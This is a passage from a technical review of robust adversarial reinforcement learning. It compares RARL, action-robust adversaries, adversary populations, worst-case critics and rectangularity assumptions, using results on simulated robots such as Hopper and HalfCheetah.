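3. Update $\mu$ using the states and the protagonist's own actions and rewards. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, $N_\mu$, with new runs each time.
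4. Freeze the improved $\mu$. Collect new runs and update $\nu$ using the states and the adversary's own actions and rewards. Repeat this $N_\nu$ times.
5. Go back to step 2 until the chosen number of rounds is complete.

Only the protagonist is meant to be deployed. While the adversary is frozen, its pushes are part of the environment, so step 3 is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem that any standard algorithm can handle. The same is true of step 4 with the roles reversed. Training one agent at a time avoids solving a small game at every state, which would take time exponential in the number of available actions.

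The adversary has to keep learning because a protagonist that always faced the same pushes could overfit to them. However, training the two in alternation does not guarantee a minimax policy, and Zhang and colleagues later made this approach fail on linear problems. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to fictitious play, a game-theory heuristic that often works well but does not guarantee convergence.

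### Fifty policies per task

Pinto and colleagues trained both agents with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change a policy's action probabilities. The baseline was TRPO without an adversary. Every policy was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Training lasted 100 iterations for the pendulum and 500 for the other robots. Because results depend heavily on the random starting parameters, the team trained 50 policies per task, each with different starting parameters.

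Pinto and colleagues tested the finished policies undisturbed, against a newly trained adversary, and with altered mass or friction. For the second test, they froze each protagonist and trained a fresh adversary against it, much as Littman had trained challengers for soccer players. RARL's policies kept more of their return than the baseline's. They attribute this to training against similar adversaries, so the test shows that the protagonist learned to withstand such adversaries but not that it can withstand other disturbances.

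The paper also uses "robust" to mean that training succeeds from most random starting points. Several of its graphs rank the policies from worst to best and plot the return at each percentile. These percentiles describe luck in training, whereas CVaR, as EPOpt uses it, concerns how difficult the environments are.

### Higher returns without a disturbance

The most surprising claim in the paper is that RARL outperforms the baseline even when nothing disturbs the robot. For the best policy that each method found, the undisturbed returns were:

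| Task | Baseline | RARL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 | 1000 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 | +6.9% |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 | −1.1% |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 | −0.7% |
| Walker2D | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 | +8.0% |

RARL's best policy is better on two robots, slightly worse on two and equal on the pendulum. The ± figures are standard deviations for the best policy alone, so they don't measure how much the result might change with another 50 training runs.

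The claim rests mainly on a different measurement, the mean return of all 50 policies as training proceeds. By this measure, RARL finished ahead on all four moving robots, including Hopper and Swimmer, where its best policy was slightly behind. On Hopper, the returns also varied much less between training runs. The adversary therefore seems to have helped typical training runs more than the best ones.

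At first sight this conflicts with the linear results, in which every gain in robustness raised the average cost. But the linear comparison was between exact optima. No policy can have a higher nominal return than the best nominal policy, so if RARL beats the baseline without disturbances, the baseline must have fallen short of that optimum. With $J^*$ for the highest possible nominal return, the difference is

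$$J_{\text{RARL}}-J_{\text{baseline}}=(J^*-J_{\text{baseline}})-(J^*-J_{\text{RARL}})$$

The first bracket is the performance the baseline loses to imperfect training. The second is the performance RARL loses by optimizing for the worst case, plus what it loses to imperfect training. RARL outperforms the baseline whenever the first bracket is larger, even if optimizing for the worst case lowers performance.

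A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a successful policy has a return of 5,000 and a failed one 1,000, and ordinary training produces a successful policy in 20% of runs. The mean return is then 1,800. If training with an adversary lowers the return of each successful policy to 4,750 but doubles the success rate to 40%, the mean rises to 2,500, even though each successful policy performs worse.

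There is good evidence that the 2017 baseline was far from optimal in this sense. Pinto and colleagues report that only a small fraction of runs on tasks such as Walker2D produces stable walking. On HalfCheetah, even the best policies fell far short of expert performance. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust methods, uses 12,135 as the return of an expert HalfCheetah policy. The comparison is rough because simulator versions differ, but RARL's gain of 351 points covers only about 5% of the distance from the baseline to that figure. On Hopper and Walker2D, the best baseline policies already exceeded the benchmark's expert returns of 3,234 and 4,592. Poor training on those tasks would show up mainly as failed runs, which lower the mean without affecting the best policy.

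It is less clear why pushing the robot should help it learn. Pinto and colleagues compare the adversary to hard-example mining, which trains a classifier mostly on the cases it gets wrong. Pushes may also take the robot into positions it would rarely reach by itself and so teach it to recover from its own mistakes. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. They also do not compare the adversary with random pushes of the same strength, which might have helped just as much.

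### From pushes to mass and friction

The mass and friction tests are more relevant to the method's purpose. Pinto and colleagues trained each policy at the simulator's standard values, then tested it at other values without further training. They varied the pendulum's mass, and both the torso mass and the friction of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, whose standard torso masses were 6.36, 3.53 and 3.53. They left out Swimmer because changes in mass hardly affect it and friction is irrelevant to it.

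RARL's policies kept higher returns than the baseline's as mass moved away from its training value, and the baseline's performance fell sharply when friction changed. In Hopper and HalfCheetah tests that changed both at once, RARL did better at most combinations. No policy had trained on a changed mass or friction, so robustness to pushes carried over to these changes to some extent.

The equation for the heavier body implies that this happens reliably only if the error is no larger than the adversary's force limit and the adversary can push where the error acts. In their version of RARL, Chen and colleagues cap the force for Hopper at 5 newtons, about the weight of half a kilogram. The extra weight of a much heavier torso exceeds that limit and acts at the torso, while Hopper's adversary pushes only on the foot. Changes in friction fit the method better because they act at the foot. Even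 when both conditions hold, the protagonist is safe only if training has prepared it for the worst pushes, which alternating updates do not ensure.

Even within its limit, the adversary may also be much harsher than any modeling error. If the body has excess mass, the resulting force is determined by the body's acceleration. The adversary can instead reverse its push whenever that does more harm, so the protagonist may move more slowly to prepare for patterns of force that no error in mass could produce.

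Random forces can stand in for many modeling errors even when they aren't aimed at the robot's weak points, which supports the basic idea of training with forces but casts doubt on the need for an adversary. In random force injection, described in *Crossing The Gap* (2020), the simulator keeps its physical parameters fixed and adds random forces to the robot's equations of motion. The designer sets only 7 to 13 force ranges, depending on the task, which is easier than choosing a range for every physical parameter. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) reports that policies trained this way transfer to real robots about as well as those trained with domain randomization. Pinto and colleagues did not compare RARL with domain randomization or EPOpt, so their tests show an advantage only over training in a single undisturbed environment.

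### The force limit as a percentile

Pinto and colleagues present RARL as a way to optimize CVaR over environments, as EPOpt does. But RARL has no distribution of environments and no worst fraction $\alpha$ to choose. In their account, the adversary's maximum force replaces $\alpha$, and a stronger adversary corresponds to a lower percentile.

Raising the adversary's force limit is similar to lowering $\alpha$ in CVaR. A higher limit gives the adversary more options, so the lowest return it can cause never rises. Likewise, CVaR never rises as $\alpha$ falls. But no formula converts a percentage into newtons, so a designer who wants to protect performance in the worst 10% of cases cannot calculate the right force limit from that figure.

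The two scales start at different points. Optimizing CVaR with $\alpha=1$ is domain randomization, whereas RARL with zero force is ordinary training in one environment. RARL's adversary can also create a gust of wind in a simulator that has none, which a CVaR adversary cannot do because it only reweights the simulator's outcomes.

They also treat time differently. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved an exact link between CVaR and an adversary in problems with many steps. Their adversary multiplies the probability of each transition by a factor $\delta_t$, subject to a budget for the whole run:

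$$\delta_1\delta_2\cdots\delta_T\le\eta$$

The worst expected cost under this limit equals the CVaR of the worst $1/\eta$ of outcomes, so $\eta = 10$ corresponds to the worst 10%. Consider a robot that crosses two slippery patches, with an independent 10% chance of falling on each. The adversary can make the first fall certain, but this uses up its budget, so the chance of the second fall stays at 10%. If it had a new budget of 10 at each patch, it could make both falls certain, even though the original probability of falling on both was 1%.

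RARL's force limit works like the second arrangement, because the adversary can push at full strength at every step. Chow and colleagues call the equivalent in robust Markov decision processes very conservative, since the worst case can occur at every step. Hundreds of modest pushes, each in the most harmful direction, may be far less likely than any one of them alone.

In another respect, RARL is less cautious than CVaR. The protagonist maximizes its mean return against a given adversary, so a rare disaster is weighted only by its probability. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites earlier criticism that RARL cannot avoid catastrophic events because it does not model risk explicitly. The percentile interpretation is best treated as a heuristic for whether to make the adversary stronger or weaker.

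### Choosing the force limit

Pinto and colleagues warn that too strong an adversary makes the task impossible. For example, if the adversary could apply an upward force greater than the hopper's weight, the robot would never touch the ground. At somewhat lower forces, the task may be possible in principle, but the protagonist falls so early in each run that it gets little experience of moving successfully.

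The RARL paper does not test how nominal performance changes with the adversary's force limit. Such a test would show how much nominal performance RARL loses in exchange for robustness, and at what limit its policies become over-conservative. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that RARL and its successors assume someone has already tuned the uncertainty set so that the policy with the best worst-case performance is also the right one to deploy.

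Implementers have had to make other adjustments. For the hopper, runner and walker, Chen and colleagues give both agents equal numbers of updates and let the adversary push from the start. For a car-racing task with TRPO, they give the protagonist five blocks of updates for every one the adversary gets, add a warm-up of 300,000 steps for the adversary, and set its force to zero with a probability of one half. The protagonist therefore also learns from undisturbed driving, which moves the objective away from the pure worst case.

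### Less favorable reruns

The closest later repetition comes from Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*. They used TRPO and an adversary that applies forces as in the original, trained with 10 random seeds, and tested each finished policy against an adversary trained specifically to defeat it. Their normalized returns were:

| Robot | Training | No disturbance | Random action noise | New adversary |
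|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Baseline | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Hopper | RARL | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| HalfCheetah | Baseline | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| HalfCheetah | RARL | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Walker2D | Baseline | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Walker2D | RARL | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

RARL no longer shows a general improvement in undisturbed performance. It matches the baseline on two robots and scores slightly lower on HalfCheetah. Against a new adversary, it has a clear advantage only on Hopper, since the differences on the other two robots are well within the reported spread. Its return on HalfCheetah falls by about three quarters under attack, despite adversarial training.

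Dong and colleagues' own method, which trains against a group of adversaries, scored 0.87 undisturbed and 0.52 under attack on HalfCheetah. A policy better than RARL's in both conditions therefore existed, so RARL's weak results do not reflect the limits of the worst-case objective. RARL was a comparison method in that paper and may have received less tuning.

RARL did even worse in reruns where the disturbance was a change in mass or friction. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) used a newer learning algorithm and found that RARL improved the worst case but had a lower average return than ordinary training on three of five robots. In *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), RARL had a lower worst-case return than domain randomization on versions of Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

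Chen and colleagues' benchmark is more encouraging. Across its altered test conditions, methods that disturb the training environment averaged 6.6 points higher than the same learning algorithms without the disturbance, on a scale where 100 usually represents expert performance. That average combines RARL with domain randomization, which has no adversary and may account for some or even most of the gain.

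## Adversaries that alter the agent's actions, singly and in groups

RARL's designer has to decide where on the robot the adversary may push. A more general option lets the adversary alter the commands that the policy sends to the motors. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two such adversaries and works out when the minimax policy has to randomize. Later experiments showed that a protagonist trained against a single adversary of this kind may adapt to that adversary and remain fragile against others.

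### Replacing an action or adding to it

In the probabilistic model, the robot carries out the adversary's action with probability $\alpha$ and the protagonist's action otherwise. If $\pi$ is the protagonist's policy and $\bar\pi$ the adversary's, the robot behaves as though it followed the mixture

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\bar\pi(a\mid s)$$

In the noisy model, the robot always carries out a weighted average of the protagonist's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$:

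$$a_{\text{executed}}=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a$$

The adversary budget, $\alpha$, is between 0 and 1. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, motor commands range from −1 to 1, the protagonist commands 0.5 and the adversary commands −1. In the probabilistic model, the motor receives 0.5 nine times in ten and −1 the rest of the time. In the noisy model, it receives 0.35 every time. Tessler and colleagues liken the first model to sudden shoves and the second to a constant opposing force, such as the effect of a heavier body.

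The designer sets one number instead of a range for every physical parameter, but that number still defines an uncertainty set. In the probabilistic model, the set contains every environment in which the next state follows from the protagonist's action with probability $1-\alpha$ and from some other available action with probability $\alpha$. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) notes that this set is closely related to those based on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. By that measure, the adversary can shift the next state's distribution by at most $\alpha$.

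An adversary that alters the agent's actions can cause only outcomes that the robot's own motors could produce. If no motor moves the robot sideways, the adversary can't imitate a sideways gust. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), action-robust models are better suited to uncertain actions than to lasting disturbances to the dynamics.

They also leave out some ways of interfering with actions. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) trained two adversaries, with equal training budgets, against a player of Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card game. The first adversary replaced the player's action with another legal one, which lowered the player's mean reward from −0.02 to −0.24. The second removed actions from the player's options and lowered it to −1.01.

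### When the protagonist has to randomize

In the probabilistic model, only one of the two actions takes effect at any step. The robust Bellman update therefore splits into two separate choices:

$$V_{n+1}(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_{a}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\,V_n(s')\big]+\alpha\min_{\bar a}\big[r(s,\bar a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\,V_n(s')\big]$$

The protagonist takes the best action according to the values $V_n$, and the adversary takes the worst. The protagonist is cautious only because of those values. For example, a robot walking along a cliff keeps farther from the edge because states near the edge have low values, as a single replaced step there could send it over. Tessler and colleagues proved that this game has a deterministic minimax policy, and that it makes no difference which side commits to its policy first.

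Neither result holds for the noisy model in general. In an invented one-step task, for example, a robot has to jump to either side to avoid a falling object, and its reward is the size of the executed action, $|a_{\text{executed}}|$. With $\alpha=0.1$, a protagonist that always commands 1 gets 0.8 against an adversary that always commands −1. If the protagonist instead chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability, it averages 0.9 whatever the adversary does. A protagonist that doesn't randomize can guarantee 0.9 only if the adversary has to commit first.

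For problems with a finite number of states, Tessler and colleagues solve the probabilistic game by repeating three steps:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and compute the best protagonist against it.
2. Find the most harmful action in each state, given the resulting values.
3. Move the adversary's policy a fraction $\eta$ of the way toward those actions.

Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$. With $\gamma=0.9$, that factor is 0.9 for a full step ($\eta=1$) and 0.99 for a step of one tenth ($\eta=0.1$). Smaller steps converge more slowly, but the team expects them to be less sensitive to errors.

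In Zhang and colleagues' linear example, optimizing the protagonist against a frozen adversary was dangerous because the protagonist could improve its score without limit by making the system unstable. Here the rewards are bounded, so that can't happen.

### Tests on robots with changed masses

For simulated robots, Tessler and colleagues adapted DDPG, an algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate the return. They added a third network as the adversary and updated the protagonist $N$ times for each adversary update. Both players' networks output a single action for each state, so in the noisy model the search may exclude the minimax policy.

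The team tuned both versions on Hopper, trying five values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2, four values of $N$ from 2 to 20 and three kinds of exploration, with five random seeds for each combination. They then removed the adversary and ran each finished policy 100 times on hoppers with masses not used in training. The probabilistic version did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15 and did worse outside that range. The noisy version was often competitive, but small changes to its settings could alter its performance radically, with no clear pattern.

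With the settings chosen on Hopper, both versions outperformed ordinary DDPG on most of the other robots, with and without disturbances. As with RARL, a gain without disturbances means ordinary training had fallen short of the best nominal policy. The adversary may have helped the agent explore. On Hopper, the probabilistic version beat the baseline even without the random noise that DDPG normally uses for exploration.

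Another experiment kept the robust objective but collected the training data without the adversary's interference. The noisy version kept most of its advantage, but the probabilistic version's gains depended on both the robust objective and the interference.

On InvertedPendulum, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not have suited the task, or that the adversary was too strong for the protagonist to learn to balance the pole.

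They also reversed the update ratio so that the adversary learned faster than the protagonist. This did not change the objective, and in theory the probabilistic game has the same solution either way, but performance fell. The drop may have occurred because the protagonist received fewer updates or because the faster adversary pushed training toward a poor solution.

### Leaning against a wind that stops

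In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) argued that training against a single adversary can leave a protagonist fragile, and can even make it less robust. In their example, a robot learns to walk east while an adversary produces wind from the north or the south. If the wind in each state always comes from the same side, the robot learns to lean against it. When the wind stops, the robot keeps leaning and may become unstable.

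Some invented returns show the consequences:

| Policy | North wind | South wind | No wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk normally | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Lean north | 90 | 10 | 40 |
| Lean south | 10 | 90 | 40 |
| Walk carefully | 60 | 60 | 70 |

A protagonist trained only against north wind learns to lean north and earns a high training return of 90. Compared with walking normally, leaning north lowers its return in calm weather by 60 points and its worst-case return from 20 to 10. When the adversary next learns, it switches to south wind, and the protagonist then learns to lean south. The two can keep cycling this way without the protagonist ever learning the careful walk.

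The careful walk has the best worst case, but no single wind teaches it, because leaning always does better against a known wind. The adversary needs a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over policies. A pure strategy is one policy used every time. In the general form of the game, both sides may mix:

$$\max_{p}\ \min_{q}\ \mathbb E_{\theta\sim p,\ \omega\sim q}\,[h(\theta,\omega)]$$

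Here $h(\theta,\omega)$ is the return when protagonist $\theta$ plays against adversary $\omega$, and $p$ and $q$ are the two distributions. Most earlier methods searched for one $\theta$ and one $\omega$. In the wind example, suppose the adversary tosses a coin before each run to pick north or south. Leaning either way then averages 50 and walking carefully averages 60, so walking carefully is the protagonist's best reply.

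Randomizing at every step doesn't have the same effect. A typical policy network outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve and draws a new action from it at each step. The wind stays predictable if the spread is small, but if it is large, the gusts cancel out over time, and the protagonist never learns that a strong wind might blow from one side for a whole run.

### Training against a population

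Vinitsky and colleagues approximate a mixed strategy with a group of adversaries. Their method, Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP), works as follows:

1. Give the protagonist and each of $n$ adversaries random starting parameters.
2. Before each run, pick one adversary, with equal chances for all, and run it with the protagonist until the run ends.
3. After a batch of runs, update the protagonist on all of them and each adversary on only those in which it took part.
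4. Repeat until training converges.

The objective has no term that rewards the adversaries for differing from one another. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on random starting parameters and noise in the updates to produce variety. If the protagonist prepares too specifically for one attack, another adversary can gain by finding a different attack.

Using a population of adversaries changes the training more than the objective. Against a fixed protagonist, every adversary tries to minimize the same return, so a group of perfectly trained adversaries would do no more damage than one. The group matters because the players learn together, and each protagonist update draws on several different attacks. Vinitsky and colleagues say they lack a compelling theory of why this helps. A population may approximate a mixed strategy, or it may raise the chance that at least one adversary is strong. They leave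 open whether a single adversary with an added source of randomness would do as well.

Their experiments used a version of the noisy model in which the adversary's action is added to the protagonist's. The protagonist's motor commands could range from −1 to 1 and the adversary's from −0.25 to 0.25. The team limited the two separately because, if they had limited the sum, the protagonist could have cancelled the disturbance by always commanding the maximum.

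### Testing with adversaries from other training runs

Vinitsky and colleagues tested each protagonist against adversaries from training runs with different random seeds, because a high return in training may only mean that the adversary was weak.

Protagonists trained against one adversary did well against that adversary but very badly against those from any other run. All the adversaries had the same budget, so these protagonists were far from minimax policies. Protagonists trained against three adversaries were generally robust to adversaries from any run. Weaker adversaries could also explain this result, but Vinitsky and colleagues consider the improvement real because these protagonists also coped better with changes in mass and friction.

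Swapping adversaries can show that a policy is fragile but not that it is robust, because the swapped adversaries never trained against it. A similar problem arises with adversaries that corrupt an agent's observations. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained six agents with different defenses and attacked each with 432 differently tuned versions of one learned adversary. Versions that worked against one defense often failed against others. The final evaluation used 2,328 attackers of three kinds for each agent.

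### Returns with changed mass and friction

Vinitsky and colleagues also tested their protagonists without an adversary, on robots with altered physical parameters. The validation tests varied torso mass and overall friction over a grid. For Hopper, both ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 times the standard value. For HalfCheetah and Ant, a four-legged robot, mass ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times the standard value and friction from 0.1 to 0.9 times. In eight held-out tests, some parts of the body had the highest friction in the range and other parts had the lowest. The table shows mean returns over ten random seeds.

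| Robot and test | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1182 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 | 2662 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah, validation | 5659 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 | 3864 |
| HalfCheetah, held-out | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant, validation | 6336 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 | 6743 |
| Ant, held-out | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

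Training against one adversary had inconsistent effects. It nearly doubled Hopper's held-out return but lowered its validation return by 7%, and it changed HalfCheetah's returns by little more than 1% in either direction. Pinto and colleagues had reported better results with RARL. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the results differ because RARL's adversary pushes at hand-picked points.

Training against three adversaries raised Hopper's validation return by 73% and more than tripled its held-out return, which almost matched domain randomization's. On Ant, the number of adversaries made little difference. Domain randomization had an advantage in the validation tests because it trained on exactly the ranges those tests used. The other methods benefited from those ranges less directly, since the team used the validation returns to choose training settings.

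On Hopper, the held-out return rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then generally declined as it increased to eleven. The total number of simulated steps stayed the same, so each adversary in a larger group had less training. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the protagonist learned to exploit undertrained opponents, but they did not confirm this. On HalfCheetah, training with five adversaries worked better than training with three.

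*DiffFP* (2025) describes diminishing returns, extra computation and sensitivity to how the adversaries are tuned as common problems of population methods. The benefit of a group of adversaries may also depend on the type of action. Hsu and Pajic write in *Robust Control via Adversarial Training* that the improvement from a group is not obvious when the agent chooses from a short list of actions instead of a continuous range.

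### Why domain randomization failed on HalfCheetah

Domain randomization scored 3864 on HalfCheetah's validation tests, against 5659 for training with no disturbance, even though domain randomization trained on the same range used for validation. Friction in that range went from 0.1 to 0.9 times the standard value, so the protagonist never trained at standard friction. It became much better than the others at very low friction and much worse elsewhere.

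Vinitsky and colleagues first suspected the objective, because maximizing average return lets a policy give up return in some environments to gain more in others. To test the effect of the range, they retrained with friction between 0.5 and 1.5 times the standard value, and domain randomization became the most robust method.

The objective cannot fully explain the first result, since the ordinary policy's average over the same range was 46% higher. Training therefore missed a policy that was better by domain randomization's own measure. Vinitsky and colleagues also conclude that optimization difficulties were partly to blame. Very slippery floors may have made it hard to learn to run at all. The adversarial methods avoided that difficulty because their simulator kept friction at its standard value.

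### Losing performance without becoming robust

Vinitsky's population method did badly when Dong and colleagues later included it in their tests of RARL. On Walker2D without a disturbance, its normalized return was 0.43, compared with 0.85 for ordinary training. Against newly trained adversaries, it scored 0.34 and ordinary training scored 0.36. The method therefore roughly halved undisturbed performance without protecting the policy against these adversaries.

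The worst-case objective did not require this sacrifice, because their own method scored 0.84 undisturbed and 0.68 under attack on the same robot, though these means have large spreads of 0.44 and 0.23. The population method did better on Hopper, scoring 0.84 undisturbed and 0.70 under attack, but their method still scored higher, at 0.95 and 0.84.

Dong and colleagues blame the uniform average over adversaries, which gives the strongest attacks too little weight. In each round, their method, adversarial herding, estimates the protagonist's return against each of $m$ adversaries and updates only the $k$ that do the most damage. It then estimates the returns again and trains the protagonist against the new worst $k$. When they updated all the adversaries instead, the Hopper agent's performance fell significantly, even against the strongest adversary in its own training group.

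Part of their argument for a group is that trying many adversaries avoids the risk of one getting stuck at a weak attack. If a randomly drawn adversary has probability $q$ of being nearly as harmful as the worst one, the number of draws needed to include such an adversary with probability $1-\delta$ is

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-q)}$$

For 99% confidence, this means 90 draws when $q$ is 5% and 459 when it is 1%. For a neural network with thousands of parameters, $q$ is likely to be far smaller, and nobody knows how to draw adversaries mostly from near the worst one. Dong and colleagues therefore train their adversaries instead of drawing them at random. They also offer a theorem that gives a minimum size for a group of sufficiently different adversaries. They read it as showing that a modest number is enough, but a minimum size does not establish that a small group will do.

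They also present averaging over the worst $k$ adversaries as a way to prevent over-conservative policies, since it gives less weight to a single extreme attack. This works only if training is imperfect, because each adversary can still choose any attack within the budget, and if all of them found the worst one, the average would equal the worst case. The average also doesn't mean what EPOpt's worst tenth does, because the adversaries in a herd have no real-world frequencies.

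### Why a weak adversary does not cancel an unrealistic one

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness*, argue that the false confidence caused by a weak adversary does not offset the excessive caution caused by an unrealistic one. They call the false confidence over-optimism and trace it to the difficulty of finding the worst attack. The excessive caution, which they call over-pessimism, comes from allowing the adversary to create implausible situations.

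The wind example helps explain why both can occur together. Suppose the budget permits a north wind stronger than any the robot will meet, and the adversary finds this wind but misses a realistic south wind. The robot then learns to lean too far north, so it performs worse in calm weather and still falls when the wind comes from the south. Weakening the adversary would not help it find the south wind.

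The 2025 method searches for the worst distribution of adversaries instead of the worst single one, and the protagonist maximizes a lower quantile of its return against that distribution. The 10% quantile, for instance, is the return that the protagonist exceeds in 90% of runs. Dong and colleagues report consistently better robustness in their experiments. They also report that a simplified version reduces the extra computation with only a small loss of performance.

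### Estimating the worst action without training an adversary

When the adversary only adds a small disturbance to each action, training may not need a second policy at all. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, let a second critic take its place. This critic estimates the return on the assumption that every future action will suffer the most harmful disturbance $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$:

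$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}Q_{\text{adv}}\big(s',\pi(s')+\delta\big)\Big]$$

They proved that repeated updates make $Q_{\text{adv}}$ converge to the protagonist's true value against the best possible action adversary. In practice the critic is a neural network, and a few steps of gradient descent approximate the minimum, so the result is again an estimate.

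The protagonist maximizes a weighted sum of the ordinary critic's estimate and the worst-case critic's estimate, with a weight of 0.4 to 0.6 on the ordinary one, so it optimizes nominal performance directly. When the policy updates from the two critics conflict, the method removes from each update the part that opposes the other.

Nie and colleagues compared their method with TD3, a successor to DDPG, and with Tessler's training against a learned adversary. For Tessler's method, they used the higher score of the two action-robust models in each test. Each cell gives the undisturbed return, then the return under the strongest attack tested.

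| Robot | TD3 | Learned action adversary | Worst-case critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6228 / 2853 |
| HalfCheetah | 9745 / 2941 | 1461 / 676 | 12088 / 3228 |
| Hopper | 3155 / 621 | 2865 / 806 | 3618 / 914 |
| Walker2D | 3953 / 740 | 2616 / 1070 | 4725 / 1172 |

On Hopper and Walker2D, the learned adversary lowered undisturbed returns but raised returns under attack. On Ant and HalfCheetah, it lowered both. HalfCheetah's returns fell by 85% without a disturbance and by 77% under attack. The policy in the last column is better in both conditions on every robot, so the worst-case objective did not require those losses. As with the reruns of RARL, Tessler's training may not have been tuned enough.

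Conflicting updates appear to be one source of lost performance. When Nie and colleagues left the conflicts in place, HalfCheetah's undisturbed return fell from 12,088 to 10,458 and its return under attack fell from 3228 to 2954. The robustness figures warrant some caution because the strongest attack tested used the same kind of critic that the method trains against. A separately trained adversary might find weaknesses that this attack missed.

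## Adversaries that change mass, friction and other physical parameters

An adversary that pushes a robot or alters its commands can only imitate the effects of a wrong mass or a slippery floor. In a simulator, an adversary can also change the mass or friction directly. The designer gives each uncertain parameter a range, as in domain randomization, and the adversary looks for the most harmful values within those ranges. How often the adversary may pick new values strongly affects how cautious the protagonist becomes.

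### A pendulum that gains energy from nothing

The robust Bellman update relies on rectangularity, the assumption that the adversary's choice at one state and action does not restrict its choice at any other. With 500 states and 10 actions, we can then find the worst transition probabilities by solving 5,000 small problems, one for each state-action pair. If one unknown mass determined all the probabilities, a mass that hurt the agent in one state might help it in another, so we would have to solve the 5,000 problems together as one large problem. Theorists still rely on rectangularity. Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026), in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study an adversary that picks the parameters of a continuously moving system, and note that their convergence guarantee may require the assumption.

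Zouitine and colleagues use a pendulum to show why the assumption leads to over-cautious policies. Under rectangularity, the adversary can give the pendulum a new mass and rod length at every step, unrelated to the previous ones. The possible harm is easy to calculate for a pendulum that swings freely without friction. Its angle $\theta$ from the vertical obeys

$$\ddot\theta=-\frac{g}{\ell}\sin\theta$$

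where $\ell$ is the length of the rod and $g$ is gravity. Suppose the length lies between 1 and 1.1 meters, and changing it leaves the angle and angular speed as they were. The adversary makes the rod long while the pendulum rises, so gravity slows it less, and short while it falls, so gravity speeds it up more. Each return to the bottom then multiplies the squared speed by 1.1. After ten full swings, the pendulum passes the bottom 2.6 times as fast as at the start.

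An adversary that can change the length of a pendulum's rod during a swing can make the pendulum speed up by itself, which never happens with a rod of fixed length, whatever that length is. The protagonist then has to prepare for this behavior, even though the designer was only unsure of a constant length by 10%.

Forbidding changes over time would not solve this problem, because "long while rising, short while falling" is a fixed rule, and a rectangular set includes an environment that always follows it. Iyengar proved that when the protagonist's policy stays the same over time, a fixed choice from a rectangular set can do as much harm as one that changes at every step. Ruling out the self-accelerating pendulum requires a single set of parameters that applies in all states and stays constant or changes slowly.

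### Whether the adversary sees the action first

Full rectangularity also lets the adversary react to the protagonist's current action. Wang and colleagues give the example of a shop that orders stock while an adversary sets customer demand. The adversary can choose low demand after a large order and high demand after a small one, even though real customers rarely know what the shop has ordered. A weaker condition, S-rectangularity, lets the modeler require the same demand distribution for every order, while still allowing that distribution to depend on the stock level.

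In an invented example, a shop orders either 10 crates or none each day, and its customers want either 10 or none. The shop earns 2 for each crate it sells, and loses 2 for each unsold crate and 1 for each crate it cannot supply.

| Order | Customers want 10 | Customers want none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 crates | 20 | −20 |
| None | −10 | 0 |

If the adversary sees the order before setting demand, the shop loses 20 on days it orders and 10 on days it doesn't, so its best policy is never to order. If the adversary has to set demand without seeing the order, the shop can order on a random fifth of days and lose only 4 a day on average, whatever the demand. A robot's mass likewise doesn't depend on the command the robot has just sent to its motors, so an adversary that could change the mass in response to that command would be unrealistically strong.

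### M2TD3 and parameters that stay fixed for a whole run

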